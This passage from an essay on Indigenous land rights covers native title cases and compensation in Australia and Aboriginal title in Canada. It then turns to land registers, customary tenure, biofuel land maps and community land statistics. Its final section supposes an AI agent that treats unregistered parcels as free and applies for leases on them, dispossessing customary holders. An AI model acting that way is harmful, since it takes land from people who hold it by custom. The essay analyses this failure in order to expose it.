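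Genealogies can connect living claimants to the people whom the first settlers met, but they do not show what rules each generation followed. The Yorta Yorta named 18 ancestors, and Olney accepted that two of them descended from people who were in the area in 1788. A significant number of the claimants descended from one or other of those two.

Oral testimony is better evidence of the rules. An elder can describe how her grandmother decided who could camp at a waterhole, and what happened to people who ignored the decision. Such testimony is strongest for the period that living people remember, and gets weaker each time a story is retold. The middle of the nineteenth century may be the hardest period to cover, because nobody now alive remembers it and few outsiders at the time were asking about Aboriginal law.

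Olney found much of the Yorta Yorta's oral evidence "credible and compelling", but he gave more weight to Edward Curr's account of the old laws. Curr was a squatter who lived in the area from 1841 to 1851 and published his two books in the 1880s. The High Court saw no error, and denied that Olney had assumed writing is inherently more reliable than speech. The claimants had also relied on Curr. Still, Curr was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and he had taken up land that belonged to the people he described.

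Knowledge of particular places helps claimants show their connection to the land. A witness describes rules about an estate when she names its springs, says which family looks after each and explains who must stay away. Neighbouring peoples can confirm or contradict her account. Anthropologists can explain how many such statements fit together as a system, and whether today's rules plausibly grew out of older ones. If nobody observed the older rules in, say, 1870, anthropologists cannot supply that missing evidence.

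### Grants that end native title

A people can prove all of this and still lose if a government has validly granted the land to someone else. As in *Mabo*, the grant extinguishes native title to the extent that the two are inconsistent. According to commentary published by Australian Public Law, there have been ten High Court test cases on extinguishment since *Mabo*.

Suppose the government sold part of a clan's estate as a freehold farm in 1890. A freeholder may exclude everyone, so the sale extinguished native title there. In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the High Court held that native title does not revive even if the land later returns to the Crown, although the Native Title Act makes exceptions for some land that Aboriginal people occupy. Public works such as roads, and leases that give exclusive possession, generally have the same effect as freehold.

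The cattle station is on a pastoral lease. In *Wik Peoples v Queensland* (1996), the High Court held that such a lease does not necessarily give exclusive possession. The clan may keep its rights to hunt and hold ceremonies there, but the grazier's rights prevail where the two conflict.

The mine suppresses the clan's rights while it operates but need not end them. The High Court took this approach to mining leases in *Western Australia v Brown* (2014), which is unrelated to the 1847 coal case. Sean Brennan, in *Perplexity, native title and coexistence*, supports the approach on grounds of equality, because other landholders do not ordinarily lose their rights forever when Parliament gives a miner temporary rights. A law can also regulate native title without extinguishing it. Brennan (2014) gives the example of commercial fishing licences.

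Extinguishment therefore falls most heavily on the same peoples as the *Yorta Yorta* test, those whose land colonists settled early and densely. In those regions, governments sold more of the land as freehold, and missions and reserves did more to interrupt traditional law.

### What the loss was worth at Timber Creek

The High Court first decided how to calculate compensation for the loss of native title in a case from Timber Creek, a small settlement in the Northern Territory. In the 1980s and 1990s, the territory's government made grants and built public works there on Ngaliwurru and Nungali land. Go To Court, an Australian legal site, gives the area as 1.26 square kilometres. The court's summary of *Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones v Northern Territory of Australia* (2019), usually called *Northern Territory v Griffiths*, counts 53 acts that impaired or extinguished native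 title.

The Native Title Act gives a right to compensation on just terms for such acts. The judges divided the award into economic loss, interest, and cultural loss.

For economic loss, the courts started with the freehold value of the land and reduced it because the two peoples' rights were non-exclusive, so they could use the land but not keep others off it. The trial judge allowed 80 per cent of freehold value, which was $512,400 according to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms. That implies a freehold value of $640,500. An appeal court reduced the share to 65 per cent, and the High Court reduced it to 50 per cent, or $320,250.

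The High Court allowed simple interest, which is calculated only on the original sum, and left the $1.3 million for cultural loss unchanged. JD Supra's *Native title compensation in Australia* puts the total award at $2.53 million, so interest comes to about $910,000. That is nearly three times the economic loss, because the peoples had waited decades for their money.

The cultural award compensates people for harm to their spiritual relationship with the land. It was four times the economic loss, and there was no market price to check it against. A method based only on land values would have awarded very little, since land at Timber Creek was cheap. Halving the value for non-exclusive rights is easier to criticise. A people may have lost the right to exclude others through an earlier grant, without compensation, and the discount then reduces what they are paid for later losses.

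### Yunupingu and older losses

Most dispossession happened well before the 1980s. Compensation under the Native Title Act mainly covers acts that would have been invalid because they ignored native title. For state governments, these acts generally date from 1975 or later, because the Racial Discrimination Act was passed that year. A state that granted an Aboriginal clan's land to others in 1920 usually acted validly and owes nothing under the Native Title Act.

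In *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025), the Gumatj clan of the Yolngu found a way to claim compensation for land on the Gove Peninsula that the Commonwealth took for itself or granted to others between 1939 and 1969. The Yolngu had lost their earlier case over the peninsula in 1971. The Commonwealth governed the Northern Territory directly between 1939 and 1969, and the Constitution allows it to acquire property only on just terms.

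The Commonwealth argued that this guarantee did not apply to laws for the territories, and that ending native title took no property because native title could always be extinguished. The High Court rejected both arguments and dismissed the appeal by a majority. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* explains that ending native title by an inconsistent grant, or by vesting the land in the Crown, could be an acquisition of property. According to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu Summary*, the Court also upheld a ruling on minerals that favoured the clan's non-exclusive rights.

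In *Mabo*, the judges accepted by four to three that the Crown could extinguish native title without paying compensation. *Yunupingu* does not overturn that position for the states, which extinguished most of the native title lost before 1975. State constitutions do not guarantee just terms, as the law firm Allens points out in *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions* (2025), so a people who lost land in Victoria in 1850 gain little from the decision. The Gumatj had not received an award either, because the Court had answered only questions of law. Parliament of Australia's *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories* recorded in 2025 that their claim was still unresolved.

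### Two mines

The Federal Court applied the Timber Creek method to two large mines in 2026. The first award went to the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra peoples for the McArthur River zinc and lead mine in the Northern Territory. Their lawyers had sought $225 million. NITV's *Traditional Owners to receive millions from Northern Territory government in Australia* (2026) reports that Justice Banks-Smith described her figure for cultural loss as what society would judge "appropriate, fair and just".

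The second award concerned Fortescue's Solomon Hub iron ore mines in Western Australia, which opened in 2012 without an agreement with the Yindjibarndi people. The Yindjibarndi sought $1.8 billion.

| Award | Economic loss | Interest | Cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek, 2019 | $320,250 | about $910,000, simple | $1.3 million |
| McArthur River, 2026 | almost $745,000 | added to the award | $54 million |
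| Yindjibarndi, 2026 (under appeal) | $136,757 | $217,152, compound | $150 million |

The Yindjibarndi wanted the economic award to reflect what a reasonable miner would have paid for their consent, including royalties, but Justice Burley refused. Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title* reports that he started from freehold value and discounted it, partly because the mining leases had not extinguished native title. He reasoned that the court had to measure the effect on native title, not the benefit to Fortescue.

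Courts commonly compensate owners for their loss, not the taker's gain. But Fortescue told NITV that it pays compensation under all seven of its other native title agreements (*Record compensation payout for Yindjibarndi people after years long legal battle*, 2026). If a people can normally bargain for payment, losing that chance also looks like an economic loss. The freehold value of remote land is a poor measure of what the chance was worth.

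Burley assessed the cultural loss across the whole landscape rather than site by site, and called the mine a "vast hole in the canvas". Fences now keep everyone, including the Yindjibarndi, off more than 135 square kilometres. Middleton Cheedy, a Yindjibarndi witness, told the court that "*ngurra* [country] is gone, the spirits are gone, the water is gone".

According to Mondaq's *The Next Chapter For Native Title Compensation*, Burley read Western Australian law as requiring the miner, not the state, to pay the compensation. Western Australia and the Yindjibarndi appealed, and McNamara (2026) reports in *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling* that Fortescue has also appealed.

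### Occupation in Canada

Canadian courts apply a different historical test. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada made the country's first declaration of Aboriginal title, covering more than 1,700 square kilometres held by the Tsilhqot'in in the interior of British Columbia. The court said that terra nullius had never applied in Canada, as the Royal Proclamation of 1763 confirmed. This fairly states the legal doctrine, but British Columbia's governments denied for more than a century that Aboriginal title survived in the province.

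To prove Aboriginal title, a people must show that they occupied the land when the Crown asserted sovereignty, which it did in British Columbia in 1846. Their occupation must have been sufficient for the kind of land and their way of life, and it must have been exclusive, meaning they could control who used the land. If they rely on their present occupation as evidence, they must also show that it continues their earlier occupation.

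The Tsilhqot'in moved around their territory and did not live on most of it all year. The province wanted to confine title to places people had used intensively, such as villages. The court also included the wider areas where the Tsilhqot'in regularly hunted, fished and trapped, much of which Vattel would have called surplus.

The Canadian test would probably have helped the Yorta Yorta. They would still have had to show that they were the successors of the people who occupied the land, and that this occupation was exclusive. But the suppression of their ceremonies in the 1870s would have mattered much less, because the court would have looked mainly at the date of sovereignty rather than at every generation since.

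Canadian judges still disagree about how much use of land is enough to prove title. The Nuchatlaht, a small coastal nation, claimed about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island. They left out private land and land that neighbouring nations claimed. Their evidence included a list of 8,386 trees from which people had stripped bark or cut planks, some as early as 1541. The trial judge thought their culture centred on the sea. Because the trees stood on average within a kilometre of the coast, he was not satisfied that people had used the interior enough. He recognised title to less than 12 square kilometres, none of it above 100 metres in elevation.

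In April 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal recognised the Nuchatlaht's title to the entire area they claimed. Mondaq's *BC Court Of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title To Entire Claim Area* takes the ruling to mean that a people does not have to prove it used all of its territory. This seems sensible, since a farmer can own a farm without ploughing every metre of it, and people who take bark and timber from a forest may leave no trace in most of it. The province appealed, warning of effects on treaty negotiations elsewhere. According to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the Supreme Court announced on 15 October 2026 that it would hear the case, and a decision is likely in late 2027.

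### Cowichan and the land register

The Nuchatlaht avoided private land, but the Cowichan Tribes claimed an area that included some. The Cowichan had a summer village, Tl'uqtinus, on the Fraser River in what is now Richmond, next to Vancouver. Gowling WLG's *Aboriginal title in Metro Vancouver* reports that the claim covered about 1,846 acres and the trial took 513 days. The evidence included expert reports, ethnographic studies and generations of oral history. Few claimants could afford to gather this much evidence or go through so long a trial.

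In *Cowichan Tribes v Canada* (2025), Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared Aboriginal title over part of the area. According to OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025), no Canadian court had previously declared such title over land that others held in fee simple, the ordinary form of full private ownership. Young held that the federal government's and the city's titles there were defective and invalid. She did not invalidate private titles, which the Cowichan had not asked her to do, but she held that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title by granting them. The province must negotiate with the Cowichan about how to reconcile Cowichan title with the private titles.

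British Columbia uses a Torrens register, in which the entry itself makes a person the owner. Under its Land Title Act, a registered title is "indefeasible", so a buyer can normally rely on the entry without investigating how earlier owners acquired the land. CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) reports that Young held that the Act's sections on indefeasible title do not apply to Aboriginal title, which she called a "senior interest".

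Under her ruling, the register can still settle disputes between people whose rights all come from Crown grants. But Aboriginal title comes from earlier occupation, so its absence from the register does not disprove it. In Australia, by contrast, a valid grant of freehold would have ended the title.

Landowners object that two people cannot both have a right to exclude others from the same land. Young held that the two titles can coexist, but calling one senior does not tell homeowners what they may still do with their houses. The Cowichan say they are not claiming private land. John Carpay, a campaigner against the ruling, replies that such promises are not binding. In *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, he also reports that the area had no recorded sales in the fifteen months since the decision, and that appraisers' models put commercial values 40 to 70 per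 cent below their earlier level. These figures come from an opponent of the ruling, but owners could lose money even if nobody tries to evict them, because buyers and banks dislike uncertainty.

No private landowner took part in the trial. The largest, Montrose Properties, applied in 2026 to reopen it. According to Mondaq's *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner’s Application To Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal Title*, Young refused because she found that Montrose had known of the claim since at least 2016, and that owners should not wait to see who wins before joining a case. The Canadian Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026) reports that she also said admitting Montrose could "open the floodgates" to many others. Her reasoning is good when applied to a large company with lawyers, but weaker for a family that bought a house without hearing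 of the claim. Aboriginal people had been unfairly left out in the same way in *Brown* and *Cooper v Stuart*.

New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took the opposite view in December 2025, in a claim by the Wolastoqey. It said that declaring Aboriginal title over private land would be the "death knell of reconciliation" with the interests of other Canadians. According to Carpay, the court left open the possibility that the Crown would have to compensate the First Nation while private titles stood. That would bring Canada closer to Australia, where a land grant usually prevails over native title and the most a people can recover is money. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the Wolastoqey's appeal, which leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

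All parties to the *Cowichan* trial are appealing. Carpay says British Columbia's Court of Appeal will hear the main arguments in November 2027, and he does not expect a decision before 2028 or 2029. The province's new government plans to repeal the provincial act that implements the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, but Carpay concedes that this would not reverse *Cowichan*, which rests on the Canadian constitution.

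## Land registers and satellite maps that show used land as free

In *Cowichan*, Justice Young held that Aboriginal title can exist even if it is not recorded in the land register. In many other countries, the law gives unregistered land to the state, even when people are using it. Officials there can lease land to a company if the register lists no owner, without having to argue that herders are too primitive to own a pasture or that hunters have more forest than they need.

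### What a stranger can read

Under customary tenure, people hold land by their community's own rules, often without written documents. In a village, for example, each family might own its fields, while everybody gathers firewood in the woods and herders come every dry season to water their animals at the well. The villagers know who may do what, but a tax collector from the capital does not, and the villagers may prefer to keep it that way.

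In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how easily officials such as tax collectors can understand local practices. Governments increased it by replacing complicated local practices with standard ones that an official could record and check from a distance. Scott's examples include land surveys, freehold tenure, permanent surnames, and uniform weights and measures.

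Local practices are nonetheless precise. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott writes that local names for people and places are precise enough for anyone who knows the area, while official names serve a "stranger" who has to identify people in many areas. The same is true of land claims. A legible title is a claim recorded in a form that an outside official can read. The herders' right to the well can be definite without being legible in this sense.

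Making land legible can also change who owns it. *In a State's Eye*, Reason's review of Scott's book, reports Scott's argument that tax collectors were among the biggest forces behind compulsory enclosure, because they wanted an accurate map of who owned and owed what. Enclosure took away people's existing rights in the common land. In the village, a clerk might write the headman's name against the woods because his form requires a name on its one line for an owner. If the courts treat that entry as conclusive, the villagers have lost the woods and the headman can sell them.

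The economist Brad DeLong objected, in a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), that people whom the state cannot see may be at the mercy of someone closer. His example comes from the reign of the emperor Justinian, when a great landowner, Flavius Apion, kept armed men who beat up his tenants. DeLong doubts that one of these tenants, Anoup, felt freer because the emperor knew little about the countryside. But Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so a land register kept by his staff might not have helped Anoup much either.

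### From a parcel to an entry

Governments differ in how they register land for the first time, but the process usually goes something like this:

1. The government chooses an area and invites claims.
2. Claimants show officials where their land begins and ends.
3. A surveyor maps each parcel and gives it a number.
4. Officials publish the results and allow a period for objections.
5. They enter an owner for each parcel, and from then on buyers, banks and courts largely rely on the entry.

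A holder can be left out of the register at any of these stages. Herders may be two hundred kilometres away during the objection period. A poor family may not be able to pay for a survey. Many registers can record a right of way across a neighbour's land, but a right to water cattle in bad years may not fit any category on the form.

Land registers often omit wives. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a global survey by the United Nations food agency (FAO) and its partners ILC and CIRAD, finds that only a third of the countries reporting on women's land rights require both spouses' names on the registration of land they own jointly. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is a quarter. When a husband dies, his relatives may be able to produce a record that names only him, even if his widow farmed the field for thirty years.

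What happens to land with no entry depends on the law's default rule. According to FAO, ILC and CIRAD, states legally own more than 64 per cent of the world's land, which breaks down as follows:

| Land that states legally own | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|
| Public land that states own and manage | 28% |
| Customary land where communities have use rights | 13% |
| Customary land that governments do not recognise | 21% |
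| Land under states' private asset arrangements | 2% |

A little over half of the land that states own on paper is land that communities hold under their own rules. In sub-Saharan Africa, people hold 73 per cent of the land under customary tenure, but governments formally recognise only 1 per cent as customary. Most of the rest is undocumented and state-owned.

Chief Justice Stephen reasoned in *Attorney-General v Brown* that the Crown owned the waste lands of New South Wales because nobody else had a grant. A rule that unregistered land belongs to the state has the same effect, except that people need a register entry instead of a grant. If herders have no entry for their pasture, the state can lease it to a plantation company and register the lease. Anyone who later searches the register will find the company's lease but no record of the herders.

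Land that people use without farming it is the most at risk of being treated as unowned. Alden Wily (2025), in *Making Progress*, reviewed the land laws of 53 African countries. Only 24 recognise shared land beyond the farms as lawfully owned by the community, and 12 of those attach at least one significant limitation. Angola, for example, excludes forests. Some countries formally recognise only house and farm plots, which is close to the cultivation test. At least three quarters of Africa's customary land is pasture, forest, wetland and other common land, so such a law can protect every field in a village and still leave most of the village's land unprotected. Alden Wily thinks the colonial category of "wastelands" has survived partly because the land keeps getting more valuable.

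If the state did not own unclaimed land by default, the first person to clear it and claim title might take it. State ownership also lets buyers know whom to pay. But a government can get these benefits without presuming that undocumented land is free. Kenya in 2016 and Liberia in 2018 passed laws that recognise communities' historic land rights with or without registration, and Mali, Mozambique and Uganda also recognise community ownership based on customary occupation. In these countries, the herders at least start as landholders, and the government can survey their boundaries later.

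### How much land communities hold

Ginsburg and Kroeker-Maus (2023), in *Who Owns the World's Land?*, measured legal recognition in 73 countries that cover 85 per cent of the world's land. They wrote for the Rights and Resources Initiative (RRI), a coalition that campaigns for community land rights. For each type of community tenure in a country's law, they recorded which of these rights the community has:

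- to enter the land
- to take resources from it
- to manage it
- to exclude outsiders
- to due process and compensation if the government takes it
- to keep all these rights without a time limit

They classed land as owned by a community only if the community had all six rights. If it lacked some of them but could enter the land, take resources and either manage the land or exclude outsiders, they classed the land as "designated" for it. They did not require a right to sell, which Justice Blackburn had counted among the marks of property when he ruled against the Yolngu.

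In 2020, communities owned 11.4 per cent of the land in these countries by this standard, and a further 7.2 per cent was designated for them. The combined area had grown by 103 million hectares since 2015.

Land that communities hold without recognition is much harder to measure because no official record lists it. Ginsburg and Kroeker-Maus used formal land claims, government targets and expert estimates, and found figures for only 49 countries. In those countries, communities held at least 1,375 million hectares without recognition, or 21.1 per cent of the land. Adding recognised community land brings the total to 48.1 per cent, and they conclude that communities hold about half the world's land. This is a large extrapolation, since the 49 countries contain only 56.6 per cent of the world's land. Canada and Australia together account for 45 per cent of the unrecognised area.

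FAO, ILC and CIRAD give a somewhat lower worldwide figure of 5.5 billion hectares, or 42 per cent of all land. They find that communities have documented ownership of only 8 per cent of the world's land. This is less than RRI's 11.4 per cent, probably in part because RRI counts land in countries such as Kenya where the law recognises ownership without registration.

The differences between countries are enormous, as these RRI figures for 2020 show:

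| Country | Recognised as owned by or designated for communities | Held by communities without recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.5% | 86.7% |
| Republic of the Congo | 0% | 84.9% |
| Gabon | 1.0% | 83.3% |
| Central African Republic | less than 0.1% | 81.4% |
| Indonesia | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| Australia | 22.6% | 35.2% |
| Canada | 42.2% | 38.9% |
| Brazil | 17.9% | 2.3% |
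| Kenya | 67.1% | 1.5% |

The first four countries have the second- to fifth-highest unrecognised shares in RRI's list, after Timor-Leste. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was King Leopold's Congo Free State, and the other three belonged to the French Congo, so colonial decrees once gave vacant land in all four to the state. Those decrees cannot fully explain the high shares, because the countries have governed themselves since 1960 and could have changed the rule. Change has started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which began issuing forest concessions to local communities in 2017. Alden Wily counts its laws among the fifteen most supportive in Africa.

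People without land documents do not necessarily feel that their land is insecure. FAO, ILC and CIRAD report that about 23 per cent of the world's adults think they will probably lose the right to some or all of their land or housing within five years. In sub-Saharan Africa, where few people have documents, the share is only slightly higher, at 26 per cent. When all the neighbours know who holds a field, a certificate gives the holder little extra security unless an outsider wants the land.

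The lack of land documents distorts outsiders' view of who holds land. In Mali, Niger and Guinea-Bissau, the top tenth of landholders control all of the documented land. An investor who relied only on documents would conclude that most farmers in these countries have no land.

### Brazil's self-declared register

A false entry in a land register can do as much damage as a missing one. Brazil's Forest Code of 2012 requires rural landholders to enter their land in the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR, from its Portuguese initials). The registry is meant to show the authorities who is responsible for each piece of forest and whether that person has cleared more than the law allows. Landholders draw their own boundaries on a satellite image, and a government agency checks them later. The Code states that an entry does not prove ownership or possession.

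Self-declaration makes sense for this purpose because checking every rural property in Brazil before registering it would take many years, and because a rancher who registers land he illegally cleared gives the authorities his location.

Land grabbers also use the registry to claim land they do not own. They can draw a line around public forest or part of an Indigenous territory and receive an official-looking document with a number and a map. They can show this to buyers who do not know the law well or do not care. Banks also require registration before they lend to farmers. If the land grabbers then clear the trees and bring in cattle, they have both a document and visible use of the land, and they can ask the government to legalise their holding. A family that has gathered Brazil nuts in that forest for three generations may have no document and no visible sign of use.

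The registry does not legally give him the land, and under the Forest Code an official would have to reject his claim if the document were his only evidence. The harm comes from people who treat the document as evidence of ownership, which it was never meant to prove. Lawyers in New South Wales had misused the advice about Governor Macquarie's taxes in much the same way.

Land grabbers can also act faster, since they can register a boundary long before anyone checks it, while an Indigenous people has to wait for the government to demarcate its territory. Ginsburg and Kroeker-Maus report that President Lula demarcated six territories, covering more than 612,000 hectares, in April 2023. These were the first demarcations since before his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, took office in 2019.

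A government can and should block register entries that overlap a demarcated territory, but this protects only land already on the official map. RRI estimates that Brazilian communities hold another 18.9 million hectares without recognition. On that land, an automated overlap check may have nothing to compare a new entry with.

### Maps of "marginal" land

Unlike a land register, a satellite map of vegetation has no place to record an owner's name. This became a problem around 2010, when the United States and the European Union were promoting biofuels (fuels made from plants). Critics warned that fuel crops would compete with food, and supporters replied that farmers could grow them on "marginal" land, which is too poor for food crops but good enough for hardy grasses or oil-bearing shrubs.

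In 2010 Ximing Cai and colleagues published a world map of such land. They scored the land's productivity from its soil, slope, temperature and humidity, then compared the scores with a land cover map made up of squares about a kilometre wide. They used no data on ownership. Depending on which kinds of land they included, they found between 320 and 1,411 million hectares.

In *Marginal lands*, Nalepa and Bauer (2012) criticise using maps like this to choose sites for fuel crops. Sensors record what covers the ground, which often does not reveal how people use the land or plan to use it. A field in its sixth year of fallow can look abandoned. Grassland looks much the same whether or not herders bring their cattle there in a drought, and a wood where people collect medicine and building poles looks like any other. Small fields also disappear at a resolution of one square kilometre, which is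 a hundred hectares. In Ethiopia, nearly two thirds of farms cover less than one hectare.

Nalepa and Bauer also object that land is marginal only in relation to prices and to people's other options, which change. A family may depend on a hillside to feed its goats even if growing maize there would lose money. A map of poor soils is therefore evidence that land is marginal, in the sense that a commercial farmer could earn little from it, but not that it is unused, in the sense that nobody needs it.

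In *Downgrading Recent Estimates of Land Available for Biofuel Production* (2013), Fritz, See and colleagues checked the 2010 map against much sharper images. Two of the map's makers, Cai and Xiao Zhang, took part, as did Nalepa. In autumn 2011 the researchers ran a two-month online competition in which volunteers, mostly remote-sensing experts and students in related fields, looked at Google Earth images of about 18,000 sample squares from the map. For each square, the volunteers chose one of ten land-cover types and judged how much of the square showed human impact.

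Many squares did not contain what the map said. Trees covered 22 per cent of the sample, although the map was supposed to leave out forest, and other squares were already under intensive farming. The researchers first removed land with the wrong cover, and then reduced the total again for visible human use. These are their results after correcting for the volunteers' typical errors, in millions of hectares:

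| Land counted as available | 2010 map | Correct land cover only | Also adjusted for human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed crops and natural vegetation | 320 | 113 | 56 |
| The same plus poor cropland | 702 | 505 | 150 |
| The same plus poor grassland, savanna and shrubland | 1,411 | 1,035 | 520 |
| A broader grassland estimate without known pasture | 1,107 | 814 | 375 |

The range fell from 320–1,411 million hectares to 56–1,035 million. The new upper figure understates the correction because it includes no allowance for human use. With that allowance, the range is 56–520 million hectares.

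The new figures are rough. On squares that experts had already classified, the volunteers agreed with them only 66 to 76 per cent of the time, though some of the mistakes were between similar classes. Fritz and colleagues warned against treating their numbers as definitive and said the real lesson was how uncertain such estimates are. Cai's team had also given a range, but the biofuel lobby quoted its highest figure.

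Even the corrected figures probably include a lot of land that people use. The researchers behind the grassland estimate counted grass as pasture only where human impact exceeded 50 per cent, and they acknowledged that satellite images could not rule out use by nomadic herders. A seasonal Saharan well, like those that gave nomads rights in the *Western Sahara* opinion, would hardly change the human-impact score of a square kilometre. A deer park on a duke's estate might also be classed as available if it were mostly grass.

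### Trees, carbon and wind farms

These results are old, and satellite images have improved greatly since 2013. The demand for land has also changed. FAO, ILC and CIRAD cite a 2022 estimate that countries' net-zero pledges would require nearly 1.2 billion hectares of land to remove carbon from the air, about the area of all the world's cropland. If governments carry out these pledges, they will need more than 40 times the 26.7 million hectares of farmland that investors have acquired in large deals since 2000.

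Down To Earth's *Nearly 60 per cent of customary lands in 64 countries* reports that the 2026 survey found growing industrial and commercial pressure on almost 60 per cent of the customary land mapped in 64 countries. Renewable energy projects are the largest single source of overlap with this land. A community may have chosen to lease its land to a wind farm, so an overlap does not prove that a company took land without consent.

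Machine learning can make maps of land suitable for trees more accurate without helping to identify the land's owners. A researcher can train a model on rainfall, soils and vegetation in places where trees already grow, then use it to predict where else they could grow or how much carbon they would store there. These predictions may be very accurate. But if a lineage burns a savanna every year to keep it open for cattle, the model may correctly predict that trees would grow there, and someone may then treat the savanna as a place to plant them. The researcher can exclude farms and pastures only if they appear in her data.

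Rules for responsible production can also leave people out. *Seeing Like a Standard*, by Widengard, Nightingale and colleagues, examines six African biofuel cases against the European Union's sustainability standard and argues that the standard helps narrow the view of what a sustainable biofuel is.

Climate projects sometimes help communities get title to their land. FAO, ILC and CIRAD note that REDD+, a United Nations framework that rewards developing countries for conserving forest, has encouraged the titling of customary land because secure tenure became a condition for receiving the money. Buyers of carbon credits want to know who can promise that the trees will stay standing, which gives them a reason to identify the land's owners.

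### Boundaries that do not show from above

Surveying land on foot is slow and expensive, so governments have reason to trace boundaries from aerial or satellite images. This works well where owners mark their land with hedges, walls or ditches. A surveyor can print the image, walk around with the neighbours and let them correct the lines, which is much quicker than measuring every corner.

On Mer, though, a boundary might be marked only by a tree. A sharp enough image might show the tree, but not that one family's garden ends there. A foraging clan's estate may end at a creek, but it may also end at a place in a story, which an image can't show. The herders' right to use a well at certain times of year has no outline. Images also show many lines that are not boundaries, such as a fence that a farmer built across his own field to keep goats out of the beans.

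Researchers can test boundary-tracing software by comparing its lines with an existing survey. This requires reliably surveyed land, where owners have often put up fences to match their titles. Good results there do not show that the software would work on unsurveyed pasture.

### Communities that make the record

Ginsburg and Kroeker-Maus point out that registration can still bring communities more secure tenure and additional rights, and that it remains a high priority for many of them. In Panama, the Naso people won a case in the Supreme Court, and the government recognised their rights to more than 160,000 hectares. The ruling also set a precedent for titling Indigenous land that overlaps nature reserves. A community with a title can show it to a mining company before work begins, which costs much less than proving its history in court afterwards.

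The community needs some control over what goes into the record. The World Resources Institute's *Indicators of Social and Governance Issues* calls mapping a political act and says that maps should have the support of the people whose land they show, because some of the information may be sensitive. For example, a people might want to show a court where its burial grounds are without revealing them to looters.

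Control by the community can easily become control by its chief. According to Alden Wily, thirteen African land laws require communities to elect the bodies that manage their land and make those bodies answer to regular assemblies of all adults. Under such a law, a village headman could not quietly register the community's woods as his own and sell them. She finds that the law has sometimes failed to deal with chiefs who profit from their position where governments have been reluctant to interfere with traditional authorities.

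Recognition can also be too weak to protect a community's land. Between 2015 and 2020, the area designated for communities shrank by 2.4 million hectares across the 23 sub-Saharan countries that RRI studied, because large expropriations of communal land in Namibia outweighed gains elsewhere. Only seven of the 53 African countries in Alden Wily's review require a community's free, prior and informed consent before a government or company acquires its land.

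The largest public map of community land is LandMark, which combines maps from many sources. LandMark's *Explore global Indigenous & Community land rights* covers 40.1 per cent of the world's land, while experts think communities hold or use half or more. It carries a warning that missing data does not mean there is no community land, but this warning is easy to lose. If a planner downloads the map and subtracts it from a map of places suitable for trees, any suitable community land that LandMark has not yet mapped will be marked as free.

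## AI systems that treat a missing record as a missing owner

A planner who subtracts one map from another can still phone the district office before leasing land to a tree-planting company. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task, for example by searching databases, filling in forms and sending messages. It could subtract the maps and apply for leases on every parcel in the district within minutes, without anyone asking who lives there.

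### From an empty search result to a lease

The failure would happen in four steps:

1. The system looks up the owner of a parcel.
2. It finds no entry.
3. It infers that the parcel is free.
4. It acts, perhaps by reserving the parcel for a client.

The third step is faulty, although the same inference is sound in many databases. If an airline's booking system shows no passenger in seat 14C, the seat is free, because nobody can get a seat except through that system. Programmers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the database does not record as false. The assumption would suit a land register only if people could not hold land without an entry. A family that inherited its field under village custom did not get it from the register, so a missing entry is little evidence that the family does not hold the field. Chief Justice Stephen made the same assumption about Crown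 grants in *Attorney-General v Brown*.

An empty owner field in a land database can mean that nobody holds the land, that nobody has surveyed it, that the record is in another office, or that the holder is a lineage and the form accepts only a person. Software that stores all of these as the same blank loses the information needed to tell them apart.

### An invented district

In this invented example, a district has 10,000 parcels of land, and the register correctly names the owners of 3,000. Of the other 7,000, people hold 5,600 by custom, and 1,400 have no owner.

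A system that treats every unregistered parcel as free is wrong about 5,600 of the 7,000, or 80 per cent. Suppose its designers add satellite imagery that detects use on 60 per cent of the customary parcels and never mistakes a free parcel for a used one. The imagery removes 3,360 customary parcels from the list:

| Parcels the system treats as free | Held by custom | Really free | Share that somebody holds |
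|---|---|---|---|
| No register entry | 5,600 | 1,400 | 80% |
| No register entry and no visible use | 2,240 | 1,400 | 62% |

The imagery prevents 3,360 mistakes, but most of the land that passes both checks still has a holder. To reduce the share of mistakes to 5 per cent, the imagery would have to detect use on almost 99 per cent of the customary parcels.

The result depends heavily on how much unregistered land people hold. If they held only 700 of the 7,000 parcels, the same imagery would leave 280 held parcels on a list of 6,580, or about 4 per cent. A designer cannot tell from the register how much of a district's unregistered land is held. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, where most customary land is undocumented, the first example, with more held parcels, is probably closer.

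Seasonal use is hard to see from above, so the 2,240 parcels that the imagery misses would probably belong mostly to herders and foragers, who also did worst under Vattel's cultivation test.

The designers might not notice any of this. Suppose they train a model to predict which parcels are free, and label every parcel without an entry "free" in both the training and test data. A model that reproduces the register would score 100 per cent, although it would be right about only 4,400 of the 10,000 parcels.

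### What tests of AI models have measured

No one appears to have published a test of whether AI models or agents notice customary claims to land. The argument that agents would overlook such claims is therefore an inference from how registers work and from tests of other mistakes.

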